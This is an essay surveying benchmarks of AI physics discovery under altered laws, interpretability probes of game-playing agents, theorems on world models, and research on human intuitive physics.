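In the twelfth scene, GPT-6-Astra devised a good test to distinguish between two possible laws. When a red and a blue ball collided, the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red. A second collision restored the original colours. The balls might exchange colours, or a collision might flip each ball's colour regardless of what it hits. More collisions between a red and a blue ball could not distinguish these laws, so the model made two red balls collide.

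| Colours before the collision | After an exchange | After a flip | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Blue, red | Blue, red | Blue, red |
| Blue, red | Red, blue | Red, blue | Red, blue |
| Red, red | Red, red | Blue, blue | Red, red |

Both balls stayed red, which rules out the flip. This experimental reasoning is careful, but it involves no prediction about speed, force or direction. A player could reason the same way in a game with rewritten rules, such as Baba Is You. Discoveries in scenes like this one are evidence that a model can learn new rules, but they are weaker evidence that it understands motion than discoveries in the scenes about falling or braking.

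### Finding a law on request

In several other tests, the model is told from the start what it has to work out. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters the formulas of twelve known laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses particle worlds with less familiar forces, some of which contain particles the model cannot see. In *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), the agent cannot touch anything and has a limited budget for measurements. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the laws ordinary but hides information that might help a model recognise them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world where force determines velocity instead of acceleration, so *F* = *mv* replaces *F* = *ma*.

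| Test | What differs from ordinary physics | What the model may do | Basis of the score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | The formula of a known law | Choose inputs and read the outputs | The form of the formula | GPT-5: 75.9% on average, 40.3% at the hardest level |
| DiscoverPhysics | The forces between particles | Place particles and choose when to measure them | Prediction error and a judged explanation | Claude Opus 4.7: 26.4% of worlds in one attempt, 50% in five |
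| MAD Physics | Laws of motion, fluids or quantum systems | Buy measurements, with higher precision costing more | Prediction error | Gemini 3 Flash: large errors under normal and altered laws |
| PhysGym | Nothing, but names and descriptions may be missing | Choose inputs for up to 100 experiments | The formula | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 66% with full information, 31% with the least |
| *F* = *mv* test | Force sets velocity | Read 12 observations, then write rules and predictions | Judged rules and numerical predictions | 6 of 15 trials passed |

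*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example from NewtonBench in which the formula for gravitational force divides by the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square of the distance. If a model doubles the distance, the force falls to 1/2^1.5, or about 35%, of its original value, instead of the 25% that Newton's law predicts. Two measurements are therefore enough to show that the remembered law is wrong, and the logarithm of their ratio gives the new exponent.

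The model also gets considerable help from knowing the relevant variables in advance, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. With this help, GPT-5 coped well with unfamiliar formulas when it could query the law directly, finding 90.3% of the laws with one or two changes and 87.5% of those with the most changes. When Zheng and colleagues placed the most heavily changed laws inside a complex system with other equations, its score fell to 40.3%. The laws were the same, so the added difficulty came from having to isolate the law's effect from the rest of the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to changes in the laws themselves, and its score fell from 96.5% to 69.4% even with direct queries.

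Giving the models a tool for running code had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, while the stronger o4-mini fell from 47.8% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues explain that capable models with the tool stopped exploring too early and refined a formula that was only roughly right. According to *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026), models also often fail to select the best law they produce.

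In DiscoverPhysics, the model must work out for itself what matters. It passes a world if its law predicts the paths of new particles with a normalised error below 10% and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the 22 worlds in a single attempt and 50% in at least one of five attempts. The five-attempt figure would have been 78% if the worlds had been equally hard and the attempts independent. The hardest worlds involved hidden particles or extra dimensions.

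Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 had a lower prediction error than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds, with a pass rate of 36.4% in five attempts. With more rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving after the fourth round, but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers. Such a law may be good enough for an agent that only has to hit a target.

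In some runs, a random procedure placed the particles, to measure the value of well-chosen experiments. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments. The open models did about equally well either way, so they seem to have gained little from choosing.

### How far everyday physics gets in the way

The *F* = *mv* test directly measures whether models revert to ordinary physics. The model reads twelve plain descriptions, one of which says that a block moves at its full, steady speed the moment someone starts to pull it. The model has to find a small set of rules that explains the descriptions, rewrite the rules so that another person could apply them, and use them to predict what happens in new situations. Each step runs in a new session where the model sees only its earlier written answers.

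Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. GPT-5.5's rules and predictions were correct in all five trials, and it failed three only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Judged on physical content alone, the models passed 9 of the 15 trials. According to Zhang, Gemini 3.1 Pro brought back *F* = *ma* in its first rules in four of its five trials. In three of those four, its later numerical predictions still passed. Its rules must have contained enough of the new law to give the right numbers, so the return to everyday physics was probably only partial.

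Models failed more clearly in Zhang's hardest world, where every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. No model passed any of the 15 trials. The models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the size of the change with ordinary formulas. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar difficulty in *InfiniteWorld*, where it recognised the kind of alteration but not the amount.

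MAD Physics also offers some evidence of a bias towards ordinary physics. In one of its altered worlds, an object's recent accelerations make it harder to accelerate again in the same direction, and a number κ sets the strength of this effect. Jain and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of the law and asked it only to estimate κ. Its estimates were accurate when κ was 0, as in ordinary physics, and consistently too low otherwise. A model that starts from ordinary physics and corrects too little would produce this pattern.

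The main MAD Physics scores are much harder to interpret. In the classical worlds, the error is a fraction of the diagonal of the space in which the objects move. With the basic instructions, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.29 under normal physics and between 0.31 and 0.88 under altered laws. Altered gravity cannot explain an error of nearly a third of the diagonal under normal gravity. When told to follow a systematic measuring strategy, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error in several altered worlds than in the normal one. Each average comes from three starting arrangements, so differences of this size may be noise.

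Chen and colleagues instead kept real physics in their 97 problems and removed information in steps. They first hid the description of the situation, then the meaning of the variables, and finally names such as *m* for mass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 65.98% to 30.93%, and o4-mini's from 62.89% to 27.84%. In the problems they solved, both models ran about two to three times as many experiments when they had the least information.

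The fall shows that the models rely heavily on knowing what a system is, but not that they merely recall formulas. Given a full description of a pendulum, for example, a good physicist can derive its law without running an experiment, and that derivation is a form of understanding. Altered laws test recall better because a model that answers with the real law from memory will be wrong, whereas in PhysGym the real law is correct at every level.

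### Strange laws and fallible judges

An invented law may be harder to find than a real one because it is more complex, even if it doesn't conflict with everyday expectations. The law about the red ball in LongChang includes a force, a trigger and a ten-second delay, and a model must find all three to succeed. People might also miss the delay, but Yang and colleagues did not test human players. A useful control would be a machine that behaves the same way under ordinary physics, such as a motor that pushes the ball north and switches off for ten seconds after any shock. If models found the motor's behaviour much more often than the altered law, their expectations about physics would be the likely obstacle. If they did equally badly with both, the likely obstacle would be the complexity of the behaviour.

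GPT-5's results on NewtonBench suggest that the complexity of the setting matters a great deal, at least for that model. Further changes to a law it could query directly had little effect on its score, but a more complicated setting cut the score by more than half.

An invented law may also resemble one that physicists have already studied. MAD Physics includes gravity that weakens in proportion to distance rather than to its square, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research on how such gravity would affect galaxies. This was also the only altered law whose formula their agent identified. One world in DiscoverPhysics uses a Yukawa force, which appears in nuclear physics textbooks. A model could solve these worlds by trying known alternatives, though it would still have to notice that the usual law fails and choose the right replacement.

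Several of these tests use language models as judges. For NewtonBench, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses Gemini 4 Argon to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. That question has a definite answer, so it leaves less room for error than judging whether an explanation is complete or well supported. Wiemann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to score explanations from the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and its competitors. They note that the judge rated GPT-5.5 higher than Opus 4.7 when the models had few rounds of experiments, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but they acknowledge that several judges would be better.

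Zhang used two judge models from different companies and had a person settle their disagreements when they disagreed on more than 25% of cases, but the judges' reliability still varied between imaginary worlds. A judge model may be biased toward everyday physics in the same way as the model it is judging. *InfiniteWorld* and MAD Physics avoid this problem in their main scores by comparing answers with the simulator's records or with reference values calculated from them.

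### Answering, experimenting and acting

*InfiniteWorld* and the *F* = *mv* test measure only how models answer questions about what they watch or read. The models' answers don't affect what happens next, so the results show whether a model can recognise or describe altered physics, but not whether it could act in such a world, for example by crossing a gap in weaker gravity.

In NewtonBench, PhysGym and DiscoverPhysics, the model chooses experiments, and in MAD Physics it chooses measurements. These choices are actions in that a poor one leaves the model with poor evidence. But the model sets up each trial exactly by specifying a list of numbers, so it never has to catch, steer or balance anything.

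LongChang comes closest to physical action. In the scene with the northward force, GPT-6-Astra built a flat weighing pan, but the red ball drifted off it. The model then added walls and let the pan move farther, and then got stable readings. It had adapted a device to a force that does not exist in everyday physics. When Yang and colleagues disabled building, the model's discovery rate across all the altered scenes fell from 16.7% to 4.8% (from 7 runs to 2), although the numbers are too small to be sure of the effect.

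None of these tests gives the agent a physical goal that depends on the altered law, such as throwing the ball onto a certain tile on the first attempt. An agent that found the law might still miss the throw, since a model can describe the right motion and still send the wrong command, as some did in DeepPHY. Conversely, an agent trained by RL in weak gravity may learn to land every jump without being able to describe what is unusual about its world.

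## What can be read from inside an agent, and what wide success proves

An agent that cannot describe the physics of its world may still have an estimate of gravity somewhere in its network. Some researchers look for such knowledge inside the network, while others have tried to prove that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its environment.

### Saliency maps

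A saliency map is a heat map laid over the game screen, with the brightest colours on the regions that most affect the agent's choice. A common way to make one is to blur a small patch of the picture, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the screen.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested conclusions drawn from saliency maps. In Breakout, an agent often opens a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can reach the top rows. The map lights up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, a tunnel somewhere else should light up in the same way. The researchers mirrored the wall of bricks in one version, and the wall, ball and paddle in another. The pattern around the tunnel changed both times, so it depended on the tunnel's position.

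They also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. When the researchers froze, reset or scrambled the displayed score, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died sooner, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map correctly identified the score as worth testing, but it couldn't show what the agent used the score for or which changes would reduce its reward.

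Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. Their own experiments cover one kind of agent in two games, so they do not show how often the maps are misleading. A more basic limit is that a map shows which parts of the screen an agent is sensitive to, not how it uses that information. If the map highlights a ball, the agent may be predicting the ball's path or merely staying level with it. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball even for agents that could not play once the opponent was invisible.

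### Readable information and used information

A probe tests whether a particular piece of information can be read from a network's activations. If *g* is the list of activations at some point in the network, a linear probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *g* for each possible answer *k* and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w*ₖ. Such probes can often find physical quantities. For example, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that speed and acceleration can be read from the early layers of large video networks.

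A successful probe may be computing a property itself rather than reading out something the agent has computed, since activations can still contain most of the original picture. The probes in the block-tower study, for example, could have succeeded by checking the colour of a few pixels. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input gives a baseline for how well it can do without the agent's processing.

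A network may compute information that doesn't affect its decisions. Suppose agent A from the launcher example is a neural network that watches a pebble fall before each shot. A probe could recover the strength of gravity from the activations that track the pebble, even though the agent still fired at its memorised 15°.

To test whether the agent uses the information about gravity in its activations, a researcher can alter them to represent half the gravity and leave the picture unchanged. If the agent now fires at 7.2°, it was using that information. If it still fires at 15°, it may be ignoring gravity, or the researcher may have altered the wrong activations.

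### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested a Sokoban-playing agent this way. In the game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by RL over 250 million steps and had no separate component for predicting what its moves would do. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could also come from complicated habits.

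The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, and did far better than a probe that received the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

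They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, as a percentage.

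| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The evidence is therefore clearest for the box's path in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. The agent evidently acts on the plan that the probes can read. The plan also became readable during training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

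This is good evidence that RL in a game can produce more than reflexes. But it isn't evidence of physical understanding, because the agent looks ahead using a game-specific rule that a Sokoban box moves exactly one square and stops, whatever its weight and however fast the player arrives. The agent also receives the board as symbols, so it doesn't have to find the boxes in a picture. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

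### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and propose giving a trained network a little training on a related task, then testing how it generalises, without looking at activations. A physicist who knows Newtonian mechanics can work out a new Newtonian quantity from only a few examples, and a network that has learned the same mechanics should be able to as well.

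They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

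The researchers then trained the network further to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is

*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, and *r* is the distance. After training on 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces badly.

In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for a short formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. Three of the five left out distance. One of these made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · *m*₁)), so doubling the distance would not change the force, whereas under Newton's law it would reduce the force to a quarter. When the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a very simple predictor, which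 looks up the two most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison is unequal in one respect, because the simple predictor was given the planet's mass. The transformer could not work out the mass from the positions it received, since a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But missing masses cannot explain the failure in our own solar system, where the researchers removed the mass by rescaling the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1. They also repeated the larger experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their relative masses. The search then returned *m*₁ · *e*^(−*r*), which at least falls with distance but is still the wrong law.

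A harder objection is that further training alters a network, so it may fail to bring out knowledge the network had before. The experiments show that the transformer did not apply Newtonian mechanics after this training, but they cannot rule out that some trace of it was present beforehand. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the failure as an open question. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

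The same study found a likely mechanism in the board game Othello. The researchers trained five kinds of network on game records, and all five almost always predicted a legal next move. When the networks then had to reconstruct the board, they often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had kept the part of the position that mattered for their original task. This training still helped with new tasks, as a transformer with it could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without it. A network can therefore learn a good deal from a game that is useful for new tasks without learning the game's whole state.

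### Running the same moment twice

Probing an agent requires a known correct answer, and in physics puzzles the interesting answers are often about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the ball would have reached the basket without the block in its way. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a set of 25 puzzle types in the style of PHYRE that can supply such answers. Interphyre saves the complete state of a simulation, including speeds and how long objects have been touching. A researcher can restore this state and run it twice, changing one thing in one of the runs. Everything before the change is identical, so any difference in the outcome must come from it.

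The researchers demonstrated this with a catapult. A red ball drops onto a lever, which throws a green ball towards a basket. They took one successful launch from each of two layouts, stopped the simulation while the green ball was in the air, and changed one thing.

| Path of the green ball | No change | Black ball removed | Red ball made smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces off a black ball into the basket | Success | Failure | Success |
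| Flies straight into the basket | Success | Success | Failure |

The black ball is essential to the first launch and irrelevant to the second. An exhaustive search found both launches, so the table shows what the outcomes depend on, not what any agent knows. A probe trained on both kinds of launch together would average over opposite effects and might find nothing. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-8B, probes predicted the outcomes of such changes better than chance in three puzzle types, but only when the researchers took the type of solution into account. The researchers did not report altering the model's activations, so the study does not show whether the model uses the information that the probes read.

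Interphyre can also change gravity, friction or bounciness while keeping the layout fixed, which many of the tests in earlier sections could not do. Its main experiments with agents instead measured how well language models learn from their own trials. On the catapult and one other hard puzzle type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved nothing without help. It solved 11% and 20% when it could try out placements in the simulator, and 83% and 96% when it also received a list of lessons a language model had drawn from earlier attempts at other layouts. With the same method, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of one type and 76% of the other.

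The lessons mix general advice with settings for one puzzle. One gives a starting position for the red ball on the catapult. Another is to try the midpoint when a small change in position has a large effect. In one run, the green ball landed at 4.78, then at −0.92 after an adjustment. The midpoint between the two settings brought it to 3.29, close enough to a target at 3.50. This search is efficient, but it relies on the simulator for most of the physics. With the lessons but no simulator feedback, Sonnet solved 19% of the puzzles across the two types, or 45% if it reasoned for longer, compared with 91% with full feedback.

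Some of the lessons' content carries over to other puzzle types. Lessons from three easier types raised Sonnet's score on the catapult from 11% to 44%. But on another puzzle type, replacing lessons from that type with lessons from a different one cut the score from 50% to 9%, slightly below the score with no lessons.

### What success on many goals proves

These methods must be applied to one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent doing nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment in its policy.

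Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, so "take the key, open the door, reach the exit" has a depth of 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The theorem applies to an agent that satisfies the following condition for every goal up to depth *n*:

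chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) · best possible chance of success

Here δ measures how far the agent may fall short, and a perfect agent has δ = 0. From the policy of such an agent, one can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a jump that succeeds 90% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate of the jump's success rate may be off by up to 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of depth 5, but by at most 0.06 if it can handle goals of depth 50. Better performance and longer goals both require the model to be more accurate.

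The proof gives the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a jump succeeds with probability 0.7 and the agent must attempt it ten times. Before it starts, it must choose whether to aim for more than *k* successes or at most *k*. A perfect agent chooses "more than" when *k* is 6 and "at most" when *k* is 7. We can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.7, without inspecting the inside of the network.

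Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model's error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition.

They also prove that depth is essential, since an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can do so perfectly with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities.

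### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the full state, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Some pushes in Sokoban cannot be undone, so it breaks the last condition unless restarting the level counts as a move. Most commercial games break the second condition because they hide part of the state from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that act partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

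Finishing a game's story, however long, is success at one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For the proof, *n* well-chosen goals are enough, but they have to make the agent weigh alternatives, which an agent following a memorised walkthrough never does. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Lumine 2's completed storylines or GPT-6 Astra's completion of Portal.

An agent that does meet the condition has a model of one environment, including its quest triggers, at one setting of the physics parameters. The theorem does not require the agent to have found the laws behind the transition probabilities, because an enormous table of what follows each action would be enough. The version of agent A that stores an angle for every distance has part of such a table, and those angles are correct for only one strength of gravity.

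The theorem therefore does not conflict with the results on orbits. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate predictor of the next state as a world model. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted the next position very accurately but did not apply the law of gravity to a new task.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 50 the error can be nearly 0.007, about seven times the probability. An agent could meet the condition without learning that a certain stack of crates occasionally collapses.

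Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that fails the condition may still have a model, because it may know how its world works but plan badly.

### Success under changed conditions

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), about agents that face new conditions instead of new goals, bears more directly on physical understanding. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents what influences what, so it can be used to predict the effect of interfering with something.

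Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. In ordinary Pong, for example, an agent can meet its goals without knowing whether the opponent's paddle follows the ball or the ball follows the paddle. An agent that also has to cope when the paddle stands still or the ball changes course needs to know that the paddle follows the ball.

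By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps performing well as an experimenter varies gravity, friction and bounciness must represent how each of them affects motion. This conclusion requires a large set of changes, because an agent could pass a single test with halved gravity by using a second table of angles.

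## Human physical reasoning and failures with other causes

Most people can catch a ball, but few could write down the equation for its flight, and many make mistakes when psychologists ask them to predict simple motions. If understanding physics meant knowing the exact laws, most people wouldn't understand it either. The contrast between physical laws and rules of thumb may therefore be too sharp. A low score can also have causes unrelated to physics, since an agent that understands how a ball moves may still be unable to see the ball or steer towards it.

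### Approximate simulation in people

Early studies of intuitive physics documented people's errors. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* gives the example of people who wrongly expect an object on a curved path to keep curving. It adds that later research traced such errors to the demands of the experiments, or found that people can make them and still deal effectively with the world.

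*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works roughly like the physics engine in a video game. The mental engine starts from an uncertain estimate of the scene and simulates the objects' motion in short time steps. It repeats the simulation a few times with small random differences and averages the results to reach a judgement.

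In their first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The model simulated the same towers, adding a random error of about a fifth of the block's shorter side to each block's position, and a random push about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation without the errors and pushes. People agreed with the exact simulation's result 66% of the time. One delicately balanced tower stood in the exact simulation, but both the model and the people predicted that it would fall. That prediction was wrong, but reasonable for anyone unsure of the blocks' exact positions.

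The researchers fitted the amount of randomness to these ratings, so the high correlation alone is not surprising. The later experiments are a harder test because they kept most of the settings and changed the question. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45° of the model's for 89% of the towers. The model also predicted how judgements changed when some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and which colour of block people expected to fall off a table after a bump. Rules based only on the shape of the scene, such as the height of the tower, predicted people's answers less well in every experiment.

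Even so, Battaglia and colleagues estimate that people run only about three to seven simulations for each judgement, and they found signs that people turn to simpler rules when a simulation would take too long. *When it all falls down* describes a mental physics engine that applies a simplified set of physical laws, but leaves open whether the engine uses simulation, rules or a mixture of the two.

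Other experiments suggest that people's knowledge depends on the task. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) found that people made large and varied errors when drawing the path of a ball in flight, but were accurate when catching the ball or releasing it to hit a target. The models in DeepPHY showed the opposite pattern. They could describe a motion sensibly and then choose the wrong command.

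Some errors are hard to explain by simulation. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues found that people judging physical scenes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Noisy simulation should not produce this answer, because the single event happens in every run where both do. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021), the same researchers argue from three further experiments that human judgements conflict with basic commitments of the simulation theory.

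An agent can therefore understand physics in the human sense and still make errors, use shortcuts and perform unevenly. Suppose a fourth agent in the launcher example always estimates the range to within 10%, whatever the gravity. It scores lower than agent A on the ordinary test, because agent A has memorised the exact angle, but it has more of the physical understanding that people have.

### Choosing a tool

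To solve a puzzle, a player has to think of actions worth trying as well as predict their results. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied this in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, using a game called Virtual Tools. The player picks one of three oddly shaped objects and places it in a two-dimensional scene to get a red object into a green area. The scene resets after each failure. In the first 20 levels, 94 people solved 81% of the levels they tried and needed 4.5 attempts on average.

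The researchers compared them with a model that samples, simulates and updates. It first proposes a placement above or below some movable object, since a tool that touches nothing is useless. It then runs four simulations with random errors in the collisions and scores the placement:

score = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it)

If the red object would stop 10 centimetres short by itself and comes within 2 centimetres with the tool, the score is 0.8. The model acts when a placement scores high enough. If it has considered five placements without acting, it tries its best one. Both simulated and real results shift its later proposals towards placements that came close.

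The model needed 4.24 attempts per level, about as many as people, and mostly the same levels were hard for both. Removing any one of the three parts made the match with people clearly worse. On ten new levels, the sampling and simulation parts were again necessary, but the evidence for the updating part was no longer reliable.

A DQN agent that had practised on 4,500 random levels did barely better than chance, even with the same updating method. Allen and colleagues infer that general habits of action are hard to learn from repeated play. But the comparison is unequal, because they gave their model a working physics engine, while the DQN agent had to learn everything from its score. The experiment supports the view that people bring a usable model of physics to the game, but it cannot show how a person or an agent would acquire one.

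Alongside their physical knowledge, people also used rules of thumb that the model lacked. In one level, the easiest way to tip a ball out of a container is to place a tool underneath, but many people kept dropping things from above and took longer than the model. In another level, one tool fits a hole exactly. Many people noticed this at once, but the model, which has to simulate a placement to learn anything about it, succeeded only 10% of the time.

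### A game without its familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on such habits. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made redrawn versions that hid familiar cues but kept the game's structure and shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

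| Version | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects become plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Harmful things look pleasant, and useful things harmful | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain objects hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
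| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, almost everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. A rule such as "keys open doors" comes from other games and everyday life, and it stops helping when the key no longer looks like a key, so by this measure people use shortcuts too. The last row may understate the difficulty, because many players gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. People coped much better with the simplified Atari games, where most changes left familiar objects recognisable.

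Redrawing a game might also slow people down by making the picture harder to process. To check this, the researchers ran a curiosity-driven RL agent on smaller versions of the game. Three of the changes made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent had no prior expectations about keys or ladders, so most of the human slowdown probably came from the missing cues. The control is somewhat weaker because the averages include only successful training runs.

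Another version turned the whole screen by 90°, so that things fell sideways, and raised the average time to about 3 minutes. A version that reversed the arrow keys had much the same effect. Both changes slowed players less than hiding what the objects were. But the rotation changed only the direction of gravity on the screen, not its strength, so the result does not show that physical knowledge matters little in the game.

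Familiar cues can also lead people to a worse result. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A player that chose actions at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

A human score in a normal-looking game thus measures knowledge of both games and physics. An agent that scores lower may lack either kind of knowledge.

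### The physics of an engine

The "laws" in all these games are lines of code. A physics engine advances the world in small time steps, and the size of the steps affects the result. Suppose an engine updates a falling object's speed every 0.1 seconds and then uses the new speed to move the object. With gravity of 10 m/s², an object starting from rest falls 5.5 metres in the first second, while a real object without air resistance would fall 5 metres. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the engine gives 5.1 metres.

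Physics engines can also miss collisions. If an engine checks for contact only at the end of each 0.02-second step, an object moving at 30 metres per second travels 0.6 metres between checks and can pass through a thin wall. The engine that Battaglia and colleagues used for their model also does not explicitly enforce the conservation of energy or momentum.

An engine's rules therefore fall between physical laws and game-specific rules. They hold in every scene the engine runs, as physical laws do, but only because somebody wrote them, as with a quest trigger. An agent that learned them perfectly would expect the object to fall 5.5 metres and might rely on fast objects passing through walls. Changing the gravity setting would not reveal that the agent had learned the engine's rules instead of real physics, because the rest of the code stays the same.

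For many everyday judgements, such as which way a leaning tower will fall, the difference between a good engine and the real world is unimportant. It matters more for exact distances and for chains of collisions, where small errors grow. Researchers can look for its effect by testing a trained agent on real scenes, as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did with photographs of wooden towers, but photographs also change the lighting, the camera and the look of the blocks. Running the same scene in two engines that handle collisions differently would isolate the effect better.

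### Control tasks

An agent can also fail despite knowing enough physics. Xue and colleagues give the example of snooker, where a player has to plan where the white ball should go and then strike it precisely enough to send it there. An observer who sees only a missed shot can't tell whether the plan or the strike was wrong, which is why Phy-Q includes an aiming aid.

Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how early experiments obscured dogs' grasp of object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists. Later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs do have this knowledge. The paper warns that a badly chosen test can also hide an ability that an AI system has, or make the system seem to have one it lacks.

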